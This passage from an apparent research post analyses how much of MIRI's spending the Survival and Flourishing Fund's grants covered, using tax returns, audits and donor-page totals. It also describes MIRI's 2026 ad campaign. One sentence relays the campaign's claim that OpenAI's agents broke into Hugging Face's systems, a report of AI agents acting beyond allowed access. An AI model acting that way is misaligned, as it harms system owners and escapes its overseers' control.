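MIRI said the money would let it hire with more confidence and make more ambitious plans. It has since started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes readers who come for the everyday news will become interested in the long-term danger. Its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

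In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including outdoor advertisements in New York and a short film for cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Its first item states that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

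rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new. It never explains what superintelligence is or why it might kill people, so in rcc's view its emotional appeal only convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. One commenter replied that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later, and that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the basic idea familiar. Another thought almost any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people care. Neither side had data on how viewers reacted, which MIRI could collect fairly cheaply by surveying people before and after they watch.

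SFF's 2026 list has no grant for MIRI itself. MIRI may not have applied, or the Recommenders may have thought that $12.9 million in new gifts was enough for now. They probably did not object to campaigns against AI development, since the same round recommended $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global, a protest group that wants AI development paused. As a host, MIRI was still due to receive the money for Eisenstat's programme and the $351,000 for AI Impacts, of which $112,000 was from Tallinn and $239,000 from Moskovitz. As of early November, MIRI had not listed a year-end fundraiser for 2026 among its updates.

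## How much of MIRI's budget the grants covered

SFF's direct grants came to 2.4% of what MIRI spent from 2019 to 2024. The share was highest in 2020, at 11.4%. SFF made no direct grants to MIRI in four of the six years.

The financial figures in the table come from MIRI's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US charities file every year, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets, what MIRI owned minus what it owed, are a rough measure of its reserves.

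| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Direct SFF grants | Share of spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | $883,000 | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| 2021 | $25.56 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 | $1.91 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
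| 2023 | $1.86 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | $1.53 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | $54,000 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Total | $43.46 million | $39.29 million | | $937,000 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The $883,000 from SFF would have paid for about six weeks of MIRI's work in 2020. MIRI finished that year with a surplus of $124,200, so if it had spent the same amount without SFF's money, it would have been roughly $759,000 short. The $54,000 from 2024 would have paid for about three days.

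Spending is a better basis than revenue for judging the grants' size, because MIRI's revenue varied widely. In 2024 MIRI relied on its savings and did little fundraising, and it earned more in interest and dividends ($619,340) than it received in donations ($595,907). MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) shows that $310,000 of those donations was restricted. SFF's $54,000 was therefore equal to almost 19% of MIRI's unrestricted donations that year, but it covered less than 1% of MIRI's spending.

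The audited accounts give different revenue figures from the tax returns, mainly because they include changes in the value of investments that MIRI still held. The *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) shows revenue of minus $490,936 for 2022, because MIRI's investments had lost $2.43 million on paper. The audited revenue for 2023 was $2,998,202. Subtracting $910,574 of paper gains and $224,584 for the value of free office space leaves $1,863,044, which matches the tax return.

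### Adding the pass-through grants

SFF's share of MIRI's budget looks much larger if it includes the money SFF recommended for AI Impacts and for Sam Eisenstat's research. The table below follows the list on SFF's homepage, which omits $30,000 for AI Impacts from late 2019.

| Year | Direct grants | Pass-through grants | Both together | Share of MIRI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 | 1.5% |
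| 2020 | $883,000 | $60,000 | $943,000 | 12.0% |
| 2021 | $0 | $303,000 | $303,000 | 1.2% |
| 2022 | $0 | $546,000 | $546,000 | 28.6% |
| 2023 | $0 | $341,000 | $341,000 | 18.3% |
| 2024 | $54,000 | $103,000 | $157,000 | 10.2% |
| Total | $937,000 | $1,423,000 | $2,360,000 | 5.4% |

The 2024 row includes all of Eisenstat's $103,000, although some of it was meant to go through Ashgro, the other receiving charity. If MIRI received half, that year's share was 6.9%. Over the six years, the combined $2,360,000 equals 6.0% of MIRI's spending.

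In 2022, SFF's share of MIRI's revenue goes from nothing to more than a quarter. MIRI records a grant for AI Impacts as its own revenue because it is the charity that receives the money. It holds the money in a separate balance and records it as spending when the project uses it. The grant therefore increases MIRI's reported revenue and spending without giving it more money for its own researchers.

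The audited accounts for 2023 show how large this effect can be. MIRI held $489,315 for AI Impacts at the start of the year and $416,870 at the end, and received $921,000 in restricted grants during the year. The only other project with a restricted balance had $5,400 on both dates, so nearly all of the $921,000 was probably for AI Impacts. If so, the project spent about $993,000 that year, and its grants made up 49% of the revenue on MIRI's tax return.

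SFF recommended only $341,000 for AI Impacts in 2023. Some of the rest may have been money from other donors, or the $546,000 from the second half of 2022 arriving late.

Strictly, AI Impacts' costs should also be excluded from MIRI's spending when calculating the share that SFF's direct grants covered, but this makes little difference. By the same calculation, AI Impacts appears to have spent about $561,000 in 2024. Excluding that amount raises the share covered by the $54,000 from 0.8% to 0.9%.

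### When the money arrived

The tables list each grant under the year of its SFF round, but MIRI may have received the money later. MIRI announced the $543,000 award on 21 December 2020. If the payment came in January 2021, SFF's share of MIRI's spending was 4.4% in 2020 and 8.0% in 2021. The six-year share is the same either way.

Most of SFF's $1.6 million matching pledge of 2025 probably went into MIRI's accounts for 2026. The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million including the match, but MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* shows only $1.94 million in unrestricted donations and grants for the whole year.

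Large gifts also make SFF's six-year share of MIRI's revenue hard to interpret, because a charity normally records an unconditional gift in full as soon as it receives it or has a firm promise of it. MIRI's 2021 revenue includes money that it was not allowed to spend until 2025. Leaving out 2021 would raise SFF's share from 2.2% to 5.2%.

However, MIRI did not record every large grant in full in the year it was awarded. Its tax return for 2020 shows $7.63 million in contributions from all donors, which is less than the $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy alone awarded it that April. MIRI must have recorded some of that two-year grant in another year, probably 2021.

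### MIRI's donor page

In the 30 April 2026 version of its list of largest donors, MIRI credited SFF with giving $3,372,000 in total, Tallinn with $1,631,447 and BERI with $1,101,000. SFF's total is more than three times the $937,000 in SFF support for MIRI's research between 2019 and 2024.

Comparing this version with the one that MIRI published in November 2021 helps to explain the figure:

| Donor | November 2021 | April 2026 | Increase |
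|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 | $1,167,093 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 | $0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not listed | $3,372,000 | |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 | $546,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | $1,101,000 | $0 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 | $0 |
| Future of Life Institute | $250,252 | $412,252 | $162,000 |

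Tallinn's total rose by exactly the amount of his 2022 grant for AI Impacts, and the Future of Life Institute's rose by exactly the amount it gave AI Impacts in 2023. MIRI does not explain the increases, but the two exact matches make it very likely that MIRI counts pass-through money in its donors' totals.

SFF's own total is harder to reconstruct. It is too large to consist only of ordinary grants, because SFF lists about $2.6 million in such grants with MIRI as the receiving charity, even counting all the pass-through money up to 2025. At least $700,000 or so must be the matching pledge or money that SFF does not list. The pledge is the most likely source, since MIRI notes that its totals include "matching funds leveraged".

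One possible reconstruction starts with everything on SFF's list up to 2025 and removes the grants that MIRI seems to have credited to other donors:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct grants, 2020 and 2024 | $937,000 |
| Grants for AI Impacts, 2019–2023 | $1,320,000 |
| Half of Eisenstat's grants, 2024 and 2025 | $348,000 |
| Matching pledge, 2025 | $1,607,000 |
| Minus Tallinn's 2022 grant for AI Impacts | −$546,000 |
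| Minus the Future of Life Institute's grant for AI Impacts | −$162,000 |
| Minus McCaleb's grants, 2020 and 2021 | −$142,000 |
| Result | $3,362,000 |
| SFF's total on MIRI's donor page | $3,372,000 |

The result is only $10,000 too low, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because with so many grants, other combinations also come close. For example, counting the pledge twice and adding the two 2024 grants gives $3,371,000.

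The reconstruction also assumes that MIRI credited Tallinn's 2022 grant to him and most of his other grants to SFF, though MIRI had no obvious reason to split them this way. However, for the rounds up to the first half of 2021, SFF's homepage lists $1,084,000 from Tallinn for MIRI and AI Impacts, almost exactly his total of $1,085,447 on MIRI's donor page in November 2021. MIRI may therefore have credited those grants to him rather than SFF. The near match could also be a coincidence, because adding the $30,000 missing from the homepage would put the sum above his total, and he may also have given to MIRI outside SFF. SFF is absent from the 2021 version of the donor page, but this is weak evidence because MIRI names only donors who want the recognition.

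MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks all donors who have given at least $500,000 but omits SFF, whose $3,372,000 would put it well above Tallinn. The reason is unclear. MIRI may regard SFF as a channel for other people's money, but the list includes BERI, which also passed along Tallinn's donations.

The totals for Tallinn, SFF and BERI add up to $6.1 million, which is a rough upper estimate of Tallinn's support through all these routes. The total covers MIRI's whole history, and some of the money came from other people or went to other projects.

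### The donors who paid for most of the work

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $15.9 million, about 17 times SFF's direct grants from 2019 to 2024, though that total includes gifts made before and after those years. If MIRI spent Open Philanthropy's two-year, $7.7 million grant evenly, Open Philanthropy paid for about half of MIRI's work in 2020, and SFF paid for 11.4%.

MIRI's largest donor up to 2024 was an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The investor's first gift was about $1.01 million. MIRI dated it to 2017 when it announced the second gift, but now dates it to 2018. The second gift, in 2021, was cryptocurrency tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

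Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159 in 2021. His donations to MIRI total $5.4 million. The two 2021 gifts were worth a total of $19.97 million, more than 20 times SFF's direct grants over the six years.

These gifts allowed MIRI to spend three to four times its revenue for three years in a row. It ran deficits of $3.4 million in 2022 and $5.0 million in both 2023 and 2024, a total of $13.4 million. The terms of the gifts allowed MIRI to spend up to $14.4 million by the end of 2024, made up of four yearly instalments of $2.5 million from the anonymous donor and all of Buterin's money. SFF's direct grants from 2022 to 2024 came to $54,000, or 0.4% of the deficits.

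MIRI's accounts show the instalments. The balance it had to keep for later years fell by exactly $2.5 million in 2023 and again in 2024, to $6,085,297, which is $492,468 more than the sum MIRI had announced for 2025. MIRI probably recorded the tokens at their market price on arrival and then sold them for less, since its 2021 tax return shows a loss of $495,133 on asset sales.

Without the two gifts, MIRI's net assets would have been about $3.8 million at the end of 2022 and slightly below zero a year later, assuming the same spending and ignoring investment returns on the gifts. MIRI would surely have cut costs or asked donors for help long before then. Another grant the size of SFF's 2020 total would have covered less than two months of its spending at the 2023 rate.

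The last of the anonymous donor's money became available for MIRI to spend in 2025. MIRI spent $7.66 million that year, took in $4.58 million and finished with net assets of $12.4 million, less than half of what it had held four years earlier. Almost all of the $12.4 million was free of donor restrictions.
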